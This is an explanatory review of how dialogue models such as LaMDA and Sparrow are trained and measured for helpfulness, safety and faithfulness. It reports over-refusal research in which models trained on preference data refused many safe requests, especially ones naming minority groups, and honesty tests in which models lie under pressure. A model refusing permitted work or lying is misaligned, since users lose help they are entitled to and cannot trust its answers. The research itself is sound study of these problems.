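# Dialogue systems trained to be helpful, safe and faithful with annotated data and retrieval

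## What do helpful, safe and faithful mean, and how are they measured?

Dialogue models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are language models trained to reply in conversations of several turns. Their developers want them to help users, avoid causing harm, and make only claims that their sources support. To achieve this, developers rely heavily on two methods. They train the model further on conversations that people (and now often other models) have rated or corrected, and they let the model look things up while it answers. Two influential systems combined these methods. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) presented Google's model of that name, and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepMind's Sparrow.

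### From predicting text to holding a conversation

A language model is first trained only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, at each point in a very large body of text. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score one. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained Google's earlier chatbot Meena this way on 40 billion words, mostly from social media conversations. Human judges more often found replies sensible and specific when they came from versions with lower perplexity.

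A model trained only to predict text can write fluently and still be wrong. Thoppilan and colleagues note that a large model given the opening of a news article will continue it with confident statements in a brisk journalistic style, whether or not they are true. The model can also write harmful text, because its training data contains both safe and unsafe passages and training rewards it equally for predicting either.

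Cleaner training text would not remove the falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that errors follow even from text without a single mistake in it. Their example is birthdays. No pattern connects a name with a date, so a model that has not absorbed a particular birthday faces 364 wrong dates that look as plausible as the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model, before any further training, to produce false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The general result ties writing to judging. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Then, roughly,

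share of errors in what the model generates ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly.

The exact version subtracts two terms, which are small when possible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Where nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, the model sorts them badly and so must also make errors when it writes. These errors are usually called hallucinations, which are plausible statements that neither the given sources nor reliable knowledge supports.

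Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a dialogue model, the examples are conversations prepared by people called raters, who may mark a reply as unsafe, pick the better of two replies, or rewrite a poor one. Conversations with these additions are called annotated data. There is far less annotated data than original training text. For example, LaMDA was first trained on 1.56 trillion words, while its safety labels cover 48,000 turns of conversation.

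Retrieval changes the model's input and can leave its parameters unchanged. A program queries a search engine or document collection and adds the returned text to the conversation, so the model's next words also depend on that text. This helps with facts that change, which a model can't keep current by memorising more. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example "How old is Rafael Nadal?", whose answer changes every year. Readers can also check the reply against the retrieved text.

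### Three goals under several names

The best-known list of goals comes from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which calls an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, asks for details it lacks, and redirects ill-informed requests, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information, including about its own abilities, and its confidence is calibrated, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

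Askell and colleagues did not think of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as independent. They reasoned that an assistant that fully served people's interests would be honest, because people value honesty, but they listed honesty separately because it deserved its own attention. They also considered a fourth H, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to correction. An honest answer may hurt the asker's feelings, but they regarded that conflict as superficial because honesty and kindness both serve the asker's interests. A request for help building a bomb to use on others creates a real conflict, because no assistant can serve both the asker and the targets.

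Google's list looks different because it consists of things a rater can mark on a single reply. Thoppilan and colleagues define quality as the average of three yes-or-no scores for whether the reply makes sense in context, is specific to that context, and is interesting. They judge safety against a written set of objectives, derived from Google's AI principles, that covers risks of harm and unfair bias. A reply scores 1 if, for every objective, at least two of three raters find no violation, and 0 otherwise. Groundedness concerns whether known sources support the reply. They assess helpfulness only for particular uses, such as teaching, where the user must find the reply helpful and must also have confirmed by independent search that it is correct.

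Sparrow's three goals are to be "helpful, correct, and harmless". Glaese and colleagues measured helpfulness by how often raters preferred Sparrow's replies to those of rival models, and harmlessness largely by how often it broke a written rule when people tried to make it do so. They took the scheme from Askell and colleagues but replaced "honest" with "correct", because their methods did not address honesty directly. *Truthful AI* (2021) draws the relevant distinction between an honest system, which avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful one, which avoids stating falsehoods. A rater who sees a reply beside a passage of evidence can judge whether the passage supports it, but cannot see what the model believes, if it believes anything, and so cannot tell a sincere mistake from a lie. Glaese and colleagues expected honesty to need other tools, including interpretability,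 the study of a model's internal workings.

They also define "correct" narrowly. A statement is correct if common sense or a trustworthy source supports each factual claim in it. This excludes some true statements, which they accepted in order to have a test that raters could apply.

Anthropic's researchers kept "honest" but did not claim to have achieved it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes its techniques as "just scratching the surface" of the problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to measure honesty by itself. It uses one prompt to pressure the model to lie and another to elicit its belief on the same point. A statement that differs from the belief counts as a lie, and the honesty score is one minus the rate of lies. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the truth. Larger models were more accurate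 but not more honest, which is good evidence that honesty and accuracy are different properties.

*Helpful* means giving the user correct and useful information or assistance for what they asked. *Safe* means not causing or assisting the harms listed in a stated policy or set of rules, so two safety scores are comparable only if they are based on comparable lists of harms. *Faithful* means reporting what is in the source without adding, dropping or reversing anything.

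### Faithful and factual

A reply is faithful if it agrees with its source, and factual if it is true, regardless of the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses this distinction and notes that some researchers had used "fact" to mean the source, which gives the two words the same meaning.

A response can be faithful to its source or factually correct without being both. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A model that repeats this claim is faithful to the passage but factually wrong, while one that writes that water is odorless is correct but unfaithful. Another common mismatch occurs when a response adds a true fact that is missing from the source but doesn't contradict it. Suppose a passage states that George Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles and released his first solo album in November 1968,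 and a model cites it for the sentence "Harrison, the youngest Beatle, released his first solo album in 1968." The whole sentence is factual, but the phrase "the youngest Beatle" is unfaithful because the passage does not contain that fact.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two tests down formally. Let an answer consist of separate claims, and let R be the reference text. Then:

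- the answer fails on faithfulness if it contains at least one claim that R does not support;
- the answer fails on factual correctness if it contains at least one claim that R contradicts, or at least one specific claim that is false.

"Does not support" is a much weaker claim than "contradicts", and the source neither supports nor contradicts the Harrison sentence. To find out how much this distinction matters, Valjakka and colleagues had a person and seven AI judges label the same 900 answers, the person for factual correctness. With instructions that stressed faithfulness, the judge GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers and missed no real errors. With instructions that stressed factual correctness, it wrongly flagged 40 and missed 17 errors. Another judge, Claude Opus 4.7, changed little between the two, so the effect depends on how each judge interprets its instructions.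 Much of what the judges called hallucination was true information missing from a short reference. When the researchers deleted the extra material from answers in a separate check, the rate of false alarms fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

The right test depends on the user's purpose, such as faithfulness for a contract summary or truth for a quiz answer. But a published "hallucination rate" may refer to either, or to something else. *FaithBench* counts the odorless-water reply as a hallucination, although reliable knowledge supports it. *HalluLens* (2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, so an outdated answer can be false without being a hallucination.

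### Groundedness and its relatives

Thoppilan and colleagues defined three measures of how well a model's replies rest on sources:

groundedness = replies with claims about the world that known sources support ÷ replies with claims about the world

informativeness = replies with claims about the world that known sources support ÷ all replies

citation accuracy = replies that cite the web address of their source ÷ replies with explicit claims about the world, leaving out well-known facts

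An invented set of ten replies shows how they behave.

| Kind of reply | Number | Claim about the world | Supported | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk ("That's a great idea") | 2 | no | – | no |
| Common knowledge ("Horses have four legs") | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Other fact, with a link | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Other fact, without a link | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Unsupported claim | 2 | yes | no | no |

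Eight of the ten replies make claims about the world, and six of those eight have support, so groundedness is 6/8, or 75%. Informativeness is the share of all ten replies that make supported claims, which is 6/10, or 60%. Citation accuracy excludes the two replies that state common knowledge. Three of the remaining six include a link, so citation accuracy is 50%.

Groundedness and informativeness have different denominators, so a model can raise the first without raising the second. If the model replaced its two unsupported claims with small talk, groundedness would rise to 100% and informativeness would stay at 60%. If it made one supported claim and used its other nine replies for small talk, groundedness would still be 100%, but informativeness would be 10%. Citation accuracy counts replies that cite their sources, but its definition includes no separate grade for how well the cited page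 supports the claim. Groundedness doesn't measure this either, because a claim is grounded if any known source supports it, even if that source isn't the one cited.

### Does this source support this statement?

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for that narrower question, called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. The system must supply a passage P along with its statement s. The statement is attributable to P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s."

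Faithfulness is harder to judge in conversation because replies depend on what came before. If a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, a system might answer "He was 25 years old." The rater has to judge the full meaning, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A passage that gives his date of birth and the date of the album supports this, although the reader must do the subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues therefore split the rating into two steps. Raters first see the conversation and the reply without the source, and say whether they can understand everything in the reply. If they can, they then see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the reply, which fails if even one detail is unsupported.

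AIS score = replies that the source fully supports ÷ replies that raters can interpret

The attribution score also has to be read alongside the interpretability score. A small version of the language model T5, with no fine-tuning for the task, scored 82.6% on attribution, but raters could interpret only 43% of its replies, so only about 36% of all the replies they rated were both interpretable and attributable. The score also doesn't measure whether P is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of sources to other measures, so AIS tests faithfulness in the strict sense.

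DeepMind's measure goes back to GopherCite, a question-answering system that quotes its evidence word for word. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply on the topic, and whether the evidence was sufficient to convince them that the whole of it was true. Glaese and colleagues used nearly the same questions for Sparrow:

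supported and plausible = replies with evidence that raters judge both supported and plausible ÷ replies with evidence

When raters thought a turn called for a factual reply, Sparrow's best version gave evidence 84% of the time, and 78% of those replies were both plausible and supported by the evidence. About 66% of all such turns therefore received a supported and plausible reply.

Answers could be rated supported and plausible without being true, even though the raters' instructions used the word "true". Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible when they saw the evidence, but 22.2% of the same answers truthful and informative when they compared them with lists of right and wrong answers without seeing the evidence. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system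 answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they saw the problem but still marked the answer as supported. Menick and colleagues point to a lack of sources as a deeper cause. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that the drink does not make wings grow, so a system that must quote something may find no quote to support the true answer.

### Citation recall and citation precision

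A long answer may contain a dozen statements and as many links, and a single yes or no for the whole reveals little about where it goes wrong. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, scored statements and citations separately, with the AIS test as the standard of support:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need support

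citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has three citations, two of which fully support it, and the other two sentences have no citations. Recall is 1/3 and precision is 2/3. Either figure alone is easy to inflate. For example, a system that cited every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Liu and colleagues combine the two using the harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. In this case it is 44%.

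A citation that supports only part of a sentence still counts as supporting if the sentence's citations together cover all of it and none does so alone. For example, if a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one source for each claim, both citations count. If one source supported both claims, a citation to another source that supported only one of them would not count.

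Liu and colleagues also disagree with Google's researchers about common knowledge. They hold that every statement about the world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. If we apply this rule to the ten invented replies, treating each as one statement and assuming that the three links lead to pages that fully support their claims, recall is 3/8, or 37.5%, and precision is 100%. The same replies have now scored 75%, 60%, 50%, 37.5% and 100% because the measures are defined differently.

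### The bot that says "I don't know"

Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial program, GenericBot, to show what a single measure can miss. It answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". On a fixed set of 1,477 conversations, raters found 70% of GenericBot's replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. When raters also judged whether each reply was specific to the conversation, GenericBot scored zero and DialoGPT scored 39%. The average of the two scores was 35% for GenericBot and 51% for DialoGPT.

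The same program would also do well on other measures. It would almost never break a safety rule, except perhaps by answering "Ok" to a hateful remark. Its groundedness would be undefined, because it makes no claims about the world and the denominator is therefore zero. *The MASK Benchmark* does not count evasion as lying. Glaese and colleagues similarly note that an agent that always replies "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless but of little use.

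A score that counts only right answers has the opposite fault, because it rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model that guesses when unsure will outrank an otherwise identical one that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, for instance, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above one half.

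## How do raters' labels make a dialogue model better and safer?

Thoppilan and colleagues at Google collected separate labels for quality and safety, and used them to train LaMDA to score its own draft replies. A program then discards the drafts that seem unsafe and sends the best remaining one.

### Collecting the labels

To collect labels for quality, raters held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA on any topic they liked, each 14 to 30 turns long. Five other raters then judged whether each of the model's replies made sense, whether it was specific to the conversation, and whether it was interesting, in that order. If a rater answered no to one question, they skipped the rest, which were also counted as no. A reply was labeled sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of the five raters answered yes to that question.

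Thoppilan and colleagues report 121,000 turns in these conversations in their text but 61,000 in their summary table, and they don't explain the difference. The smaller number is about half the larger, so the larger may include both speakers' turns and the smaller only the model's.

For safety, raters held 8,000 shorter conversations with a total of 48,000 turns. Some talked to the model naturally, some raised subjects they considered sensitive, and others tried at every exchange to provoke an unsafe reply. Three other raters then checked each reply against Google's safety objectives, and a reply counted as safe only if at least two of them cleared it on every objective. Of 48,348 labelled replies, 41,810 (86%) were safe. The labels on the rest included 5,570 for harm, 2,560 for bias and 1,260 for misinformation, and some replies had more than one.

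### One model that writes and judges

A classifier estimates the probability that a reply has a given property, such as being unsafe. LaMDA classifies its own replies. Because it works by predicting text, the researchers wrote each label as text. One training example consists of the user's words "What's up?", a marker that opens the reply, the reply "not much", the word "sensible" and the rating 1. Another ends with "interesting" and 0. Training on these examples adjusts the model only according to how well it predicts the rating. Other examples teach it to write replies, and there only its predictions of the reply's words count.

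The program judges a new draft by adding the name of a property after it and reading the probability the model gives the desired rating. The model has already processed the conversation and the draft, so each judgement requires only a few extra tokens.

LaMDA writes several drafts for each turn. The program removes any draft whose estimated probability of being safe falls below a threshold, then ranks the others by

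score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and sends the winner. Thoppilan and colleagues do not state their threshold. The invented example below uses 0.9.

| Draft | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.20 | passes, but ranks below B |
| B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3.80 | sent |
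| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.65 | removed as unsafe |

Draft C has the highest score, but it cannot be chosen because it failed the safety check, whatever its quality. The triple weight on sense can also change which draft wins. Suppose a fourth draft that was safe scored 0.6 for sense and 0.9 for each of the other two qualities. With equal weights it would beat B by 2.4 to 2.2, but with LaMDA's weights it would lose by 3.6 to 3.8. The researchers chose these weights because they worked well in practice.

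Filtering can only choose among the drafts that the model writes. To improve the drafts, the researchers ran the classifiers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training text and kept the 800,000 that scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting. They fine-tuned LaMDA to write replies like these. This applied the raters' standards, along with any mistakes the classifiers had learned, to far more text than the raters had read.

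### What size and labels each achieved

Thoppilan and colleagues trained models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters and had raters score the models' replies. Each figure is the percentage of replies that raters judged to have the property.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, no fine-tuning | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 |
| 8 billion, no fine-tuning | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 |
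| 137 billion, no fine-tuning | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 |
| 137 billion, quality and safety labels | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 |
| 2 billion, full LaMDA | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 |
| 137 billion, full LaMDA | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 |

Making LaMDA almost 70 times larger without fine-tuning reduced unsafe replies only from 15.2% to 12.0%. Fine-tuning the largest model on quality and safety labels reduced them to 5.4%. The smallest fully fine-tuned LaMDA was also safer than the largest model without fine-tuning, although it had been trained to look things up as well. All the labelled data amounted to less than 0.001% of the original training data.

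The quality and safety labels also raised groundedness from 57.9% to 67.9% before the model had learned to search. This may be because raters were told to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense.

The safety test used conversations held back from the adversarial collection, so it measured how well LaMDA handled kinds of provocation that raters had already thought of. Even on these, LaMDA was still less safe than people who replied to the same conversations. It scored higher than they did on interestingness, but they had little training and no incentive to be interesting.

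The researchers also tested helpfulness in two roles. In one, the model taught facts about Mount Everest while pretending to be the mountain, and in the other it recommended music. Raters talked to LaMDA and to the model without fine-tuning, producing 600 turns in total, and other raters judged whether each reply was both correct and useful. In the Everest role, 65% of LaMDA's replies were helpful, compared with 18% for the model without fine-tuning. In the music role, the figures were 57% and 31%.

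Both models received the same opening lines and stayed in character in 84% to 91% of replies, so they differed mainly in the content of their replies. When a user asked Everest how tall it was, the model without fine-tuning replied "You are probably not worthy of such information yet", while LaMDA gave the height. LaMDA could also search, so its advantage cannot be due to the quality and safety labels alone. About 30% of its replies as Everest still contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source, and about 7% of its music replies contained a broken link.

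### Whose judgement the labels record

The 116 people who labelled LaMDA's replies for safety came from a pool of US workers. About three quarters had a degree, and only 4% were 65 or older. The people who held the conversations, some of them Google employees, were an even narrower group. In a survey, 56% said they were aged 25 to 34 and 91% said they had a degree. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote the safety objectives for American society and do not present them as universal.

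They also combined every objective into one score. A reply that gives tax advice and one that incites hatred each break an objective, so both score 0. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, argue that yes-or-no labels are too coarse and that raters should mark how severe a violation is. But people use scales differently, and some choose only the two ends, so Mishra and colleagues test whether a higher score from a given rater means a violation is more likely, and whether that rater scores violations higher than acceptable replies. Either trained raters who follow guidelines or the other crowd raters decide what counts as a violation.

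Rare failures are harder to fix. Most people who tried to provoke LaMDA found its common problems but missed the rare ones. A classifier trained on their conversations has few examples of rare failures to learn from, and a test drawn from the same conversations is unlikely to reveal this weakness.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) examines how raters disagree about safety, which Thoppilan and colleagues did not study. It uses 350 conversations from LaMDA's safety collection. The researchers asked 123 people in the United States to rate every conversation and discarded the ratings of 19 who had worked carelessly. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority verdict differed from that of Google's safety experts in 34% of conversations. In most of these (30% of the total), the experts saw a danger that the majority did not.

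*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for raters' agreement on these conversations, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately balanced safe and unsafe conversations, so raters would probably disagree less about ordinary small talk.

With this much disagreement, a label from three people depends heavily on who they are. Suppose 40% of all possible raters would say that a reply breaks a certain rule. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters say so is

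3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

About a third of such three-rater panels would label the reply unsafe, while a panel of a hundred would almost always label it safe. The classifier learns from whichever label the three raters happened to give.

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a small set of rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the task was to judge the model's reply. Clearer instructions might prevent this mistake. Other raters objected when the model changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these replies safe, but the policy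 didn't clearly settle whether they were.

Other differences may reflect values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the model eventually replied with friendly remarks about nature and a question about Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups objected to some replies that the overall majority had labelled safe. These objections are lost when a model is trained on majority labels. Still, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* found only a weak demographic signal in the same data, and Oesterling and colleagues warn against using their group results to predict what any one person will think.

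Hiring experts does not necessarily make labels reliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 replies that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented mental health messages. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities they rated, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as a minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal.

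In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. An average of their scores may therefore describe a reply that none of them would recommend. The study shows that training and a common guide don't guarantee agreement, although three psychiatrists cannot represent a profession.

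### When the better reply is still a bad one

LaMDA's raters judged each reply separately. Many later developers instead ask raters which of two replies is better. These comparisons suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce higher-scoring replies, but they do not show whether either reply is acceptable.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, showed how much this can matter when they audited the helpful-and-harmless dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. For the harmless part, Anthropic's raters had tried to provoke a model and then picked the more harmful of two replies, without a definition of harm. The other reply became the preferred one. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred replies and sorted them into three groups:

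- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused or explained why the request was harmful;
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or misunderstanding the question;
- 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

The auditors did the sorting themselves and read each conversation only once, so another team might sort them differently. But its judgments would have to be very different for most of the preferred replies to count as good examples.

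To see what a model learns from such data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models that had received little safety training. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. GPT-2 refused almost nothing when trained only on the helpful part of the dataset. When trained on the whole dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe requests but also 34% of safe ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the count may include replies in which the model apologised for not understanding. That would fit the audit, where the preferred replies included failures to understand.

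The refusals also varied with the group mentioned. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of safe questions about discrimination that mentioned African Americans, but only 30% of those that mentioned young people. Words for some minorities, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appear more often in the harmless part of the dataset, while "young" and "old" appear more often in the helpful part. A model could therefore learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of danger. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23%. A second model's refusals fell from 26% to 21%, but the third's rose slightly, so the identity terms explain only part of the problem.

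*SEAL* (2024) found less harm in the same dataset, classing 94% of preferred replies and 90% of rejected ones as harmless. These figures don't contradict the audit, because they include the much larger helpful part, where conversations are often about things like cooking. But they suggest that a model would learn little about harm from the pairs as a whole, since the harmless shares differ by less than five percentage points. Researchers still use the dataset widely, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark.

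### Models in place of raters

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now often use a language model to produce them. LaMDA's classifiers had already labelled 2.5 million turns, but they were first trained on raters' labels for similar conversations. A general-purpose model often works from a written prompt alone, so researchers check its labels against people's.

The results can look better than they are. In LaMDA's data, 86.5% of replies were safe. Two labellers who marked replies safe at random, each 86.5% of the time, would agree on 77% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

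kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, 86% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.40, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In *IndicSafe* (2026), the kappa between GPT-4o's safety labels and those of bilingual South Asian raters was 0.64. Raw agreement varies with the task. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), gpt-5-mini matched 86.4% of human labels for hate speech. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), several models matched people's safety judgements only 62% to 71% of the time, and less than 60% of the time on self-harm. Since the psychiatrists also disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, some of that gap may come from the subject rather than the models.

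Replies also seem harder to label than requests. In *BabelSafe* (2026), which covers 13 language settings, individual people agreed with the model-made labels for 88.1% of simple requests but only 72.6% of replies. Oesterling and colleagues compared five models and found that any two disagreed on the safety labels for 10% to 20% of replies.

Some labeling errors skew toward "unsafe". When people checked a model's labels for *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), they changed 11.33% of its "unsafe" labels to "safe" but disagreed with less than 2% of its "safe" labels. A dialogue model trained on such labels could learn to avoid replies that people would accept.

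*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared its automated labels with those of one human rater. The labels matched on 35 of 38 replies that complied with a request and 18 of 21 that refused, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater classed as giving safe help. The rater may have applied that category unusually, but the result is worrying for developers who want both safety and helpfulness, because a good reply to a risky question often falls between complying and refusing.

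People sometimes adjust their labels to match a model's. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a trained annotator labelled conversations with AI companions, and the first labels agreed with the models' predictions with a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then revised the labels while looking at those predictions. The final labels may well be more accurate, but they are no longer an independent test of the models.

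Human raters are also an imperfect standard. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4's safety ratings of conversations correlated at 0.59 with the reference labels, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater. A model can therefore label as well as a typical individual, but replacing a varied group of raters is much harder.

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) tested whether a model could supply that variety by playing different people. On a set of abusive conversations, seven of the eight human raters resembled the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia, to varying degrees. The eighth rater resembled a second persona, and the remaining six personas matched no rater. Classifiers trained on the personas' labels did worse when tested on human labels, though those trained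 only on the two matching personas came closer to human performance.

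## What do written rules and reinforcement learning add?

LaMDA's raters checked replies against a list of safety objectives, but its developers merged the answers into a single label, safe or unsafe. Glaese and colleagues kept the requirements separate for Sparrow. They wrote 23 short rules, asked raters about one rule at a time, and used the answers in reinforcement learning. They started from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, and a hand-written prompt that showed an assistant answering questions politely and declining a few.

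### The rules

| Subject | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | No harmful generalisations about groups of people |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | "Do not make statements which are threatening" |
| Posing as a human | 4 | "Do not build a relationship to the user" |
| Misinformation and advice | 7 | "Do not offer financial advice" |
| Harm in general | 1 | No statements that could harm the user or anyone else |
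| Helpfulness | 4 | "The agent should not repeat itself unnecessarily" |

Some rules also state what Sparrow may do. For example, it may discuss biology and medicine in general, but it must not offer medical advice and should suggest seeing a doctor.

The researchers based the helpfulness rules on failures they saw in the prompted model. The model seldom produced harmful language unless someone provoked it, so they took the rules on harmful language from published work. A legal expert at the company helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. The researchers kept every rule short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others. They did not try to cover every harm, and they expected the list to need substantial expansion before anyone used it in a real product.

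### Two tasks for raters

In the first task, a rater read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several continuations, which then became the next turn. A model wrote both sides of the conversation, so raters chose user messages as well as replies. The researchers collected about 50,000 of these comparisons and added 23,412 from GopherCite. The raters all lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had a degree. When they chose among three replies, they agreed on the best one 67% of the time, not counting ties.

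In the second task, a rater saw one rule and tried to make the model break it. The same rater then judged the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The task produced 14,576 conversations.

Naming a specific rule helps raters find failures that they might otherwise overlook. Glaese and colleagues asked raters to target a specific rule in 538 conversations and the general rule against harm in another 540. Raters were more likely to make the model break a specific rule when they were targeting it. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few people thought to look for under the general rule, although its instructions listed it. The general rule was still useful, because at least 19 of the conversations that targeted it, or about 3%, revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

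The researchers limited how much data they collected on upsetting subjects and let raters skip any task. In 12 of 533 surveys, raters reported that trying to provoke harmful language had affected them more than similar work that didn't involve such language. These precautions left some rules with far less data than others. Raters gave 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions, but only 284 for the rule against sexual aggression.

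### The reward models

A reward model scores replies so that a program can rank them or train another model. Sparrow's training uses three reward models, all fine-tuned from Chinchilla. Two predict raters' preferences, one trained on all the comparisons and the other only on messages without search results. The third predicts whether a reply breaks a rule. When Sparrow is in use, a program ranks its drafts with the rule model and the preference model trained on all the comparisons.

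A preference model gives each possible reply a number, r. It turns these numbers into predictions of the rater's choice with a function called a softmax:

P(rater picks reply i) = e^(rᵢ) ÷ (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + … + e^(rₖ))

If three replies score 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts that a rater will pick them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

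Only the differences between scores affect these predictions, so three bad replies could receive the same scores as three good ones. The researchers therefore let raters mark every option as bad. Training then treats the comparison as if an extra reply with a score of 0 had won, which pushes the scores of the real replies below zero. This partly addresses the weakness that Chehbouni and colleagues later found in Anthropic's comparisons, where the preferred reply was often harmful too. The researchers also added a random reply from an unrelated conversation to each comparison, to teach the model to penalise off-topic replies.

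The rule model reads a conversation and then a question about whether Sparrow followed a certain rule. It estimates the probability that the answer is "Yes". Because the rule is part of the text it reads, one model can check all 23 rules.

To test whether specific rules improve the labels, Glaese and colleagues had other raters judge the 1,078 conversations again, with two raters for each rule. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.37 on whether a conversation broke the general rule. It was 0.53 when the researchers combined the answers about specific rules into one verdict on whether the conversation broke any of them. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.29 to 0.46 and 0.47 to 0.59, nearly overlap. Raters still disagreed a good deal about subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

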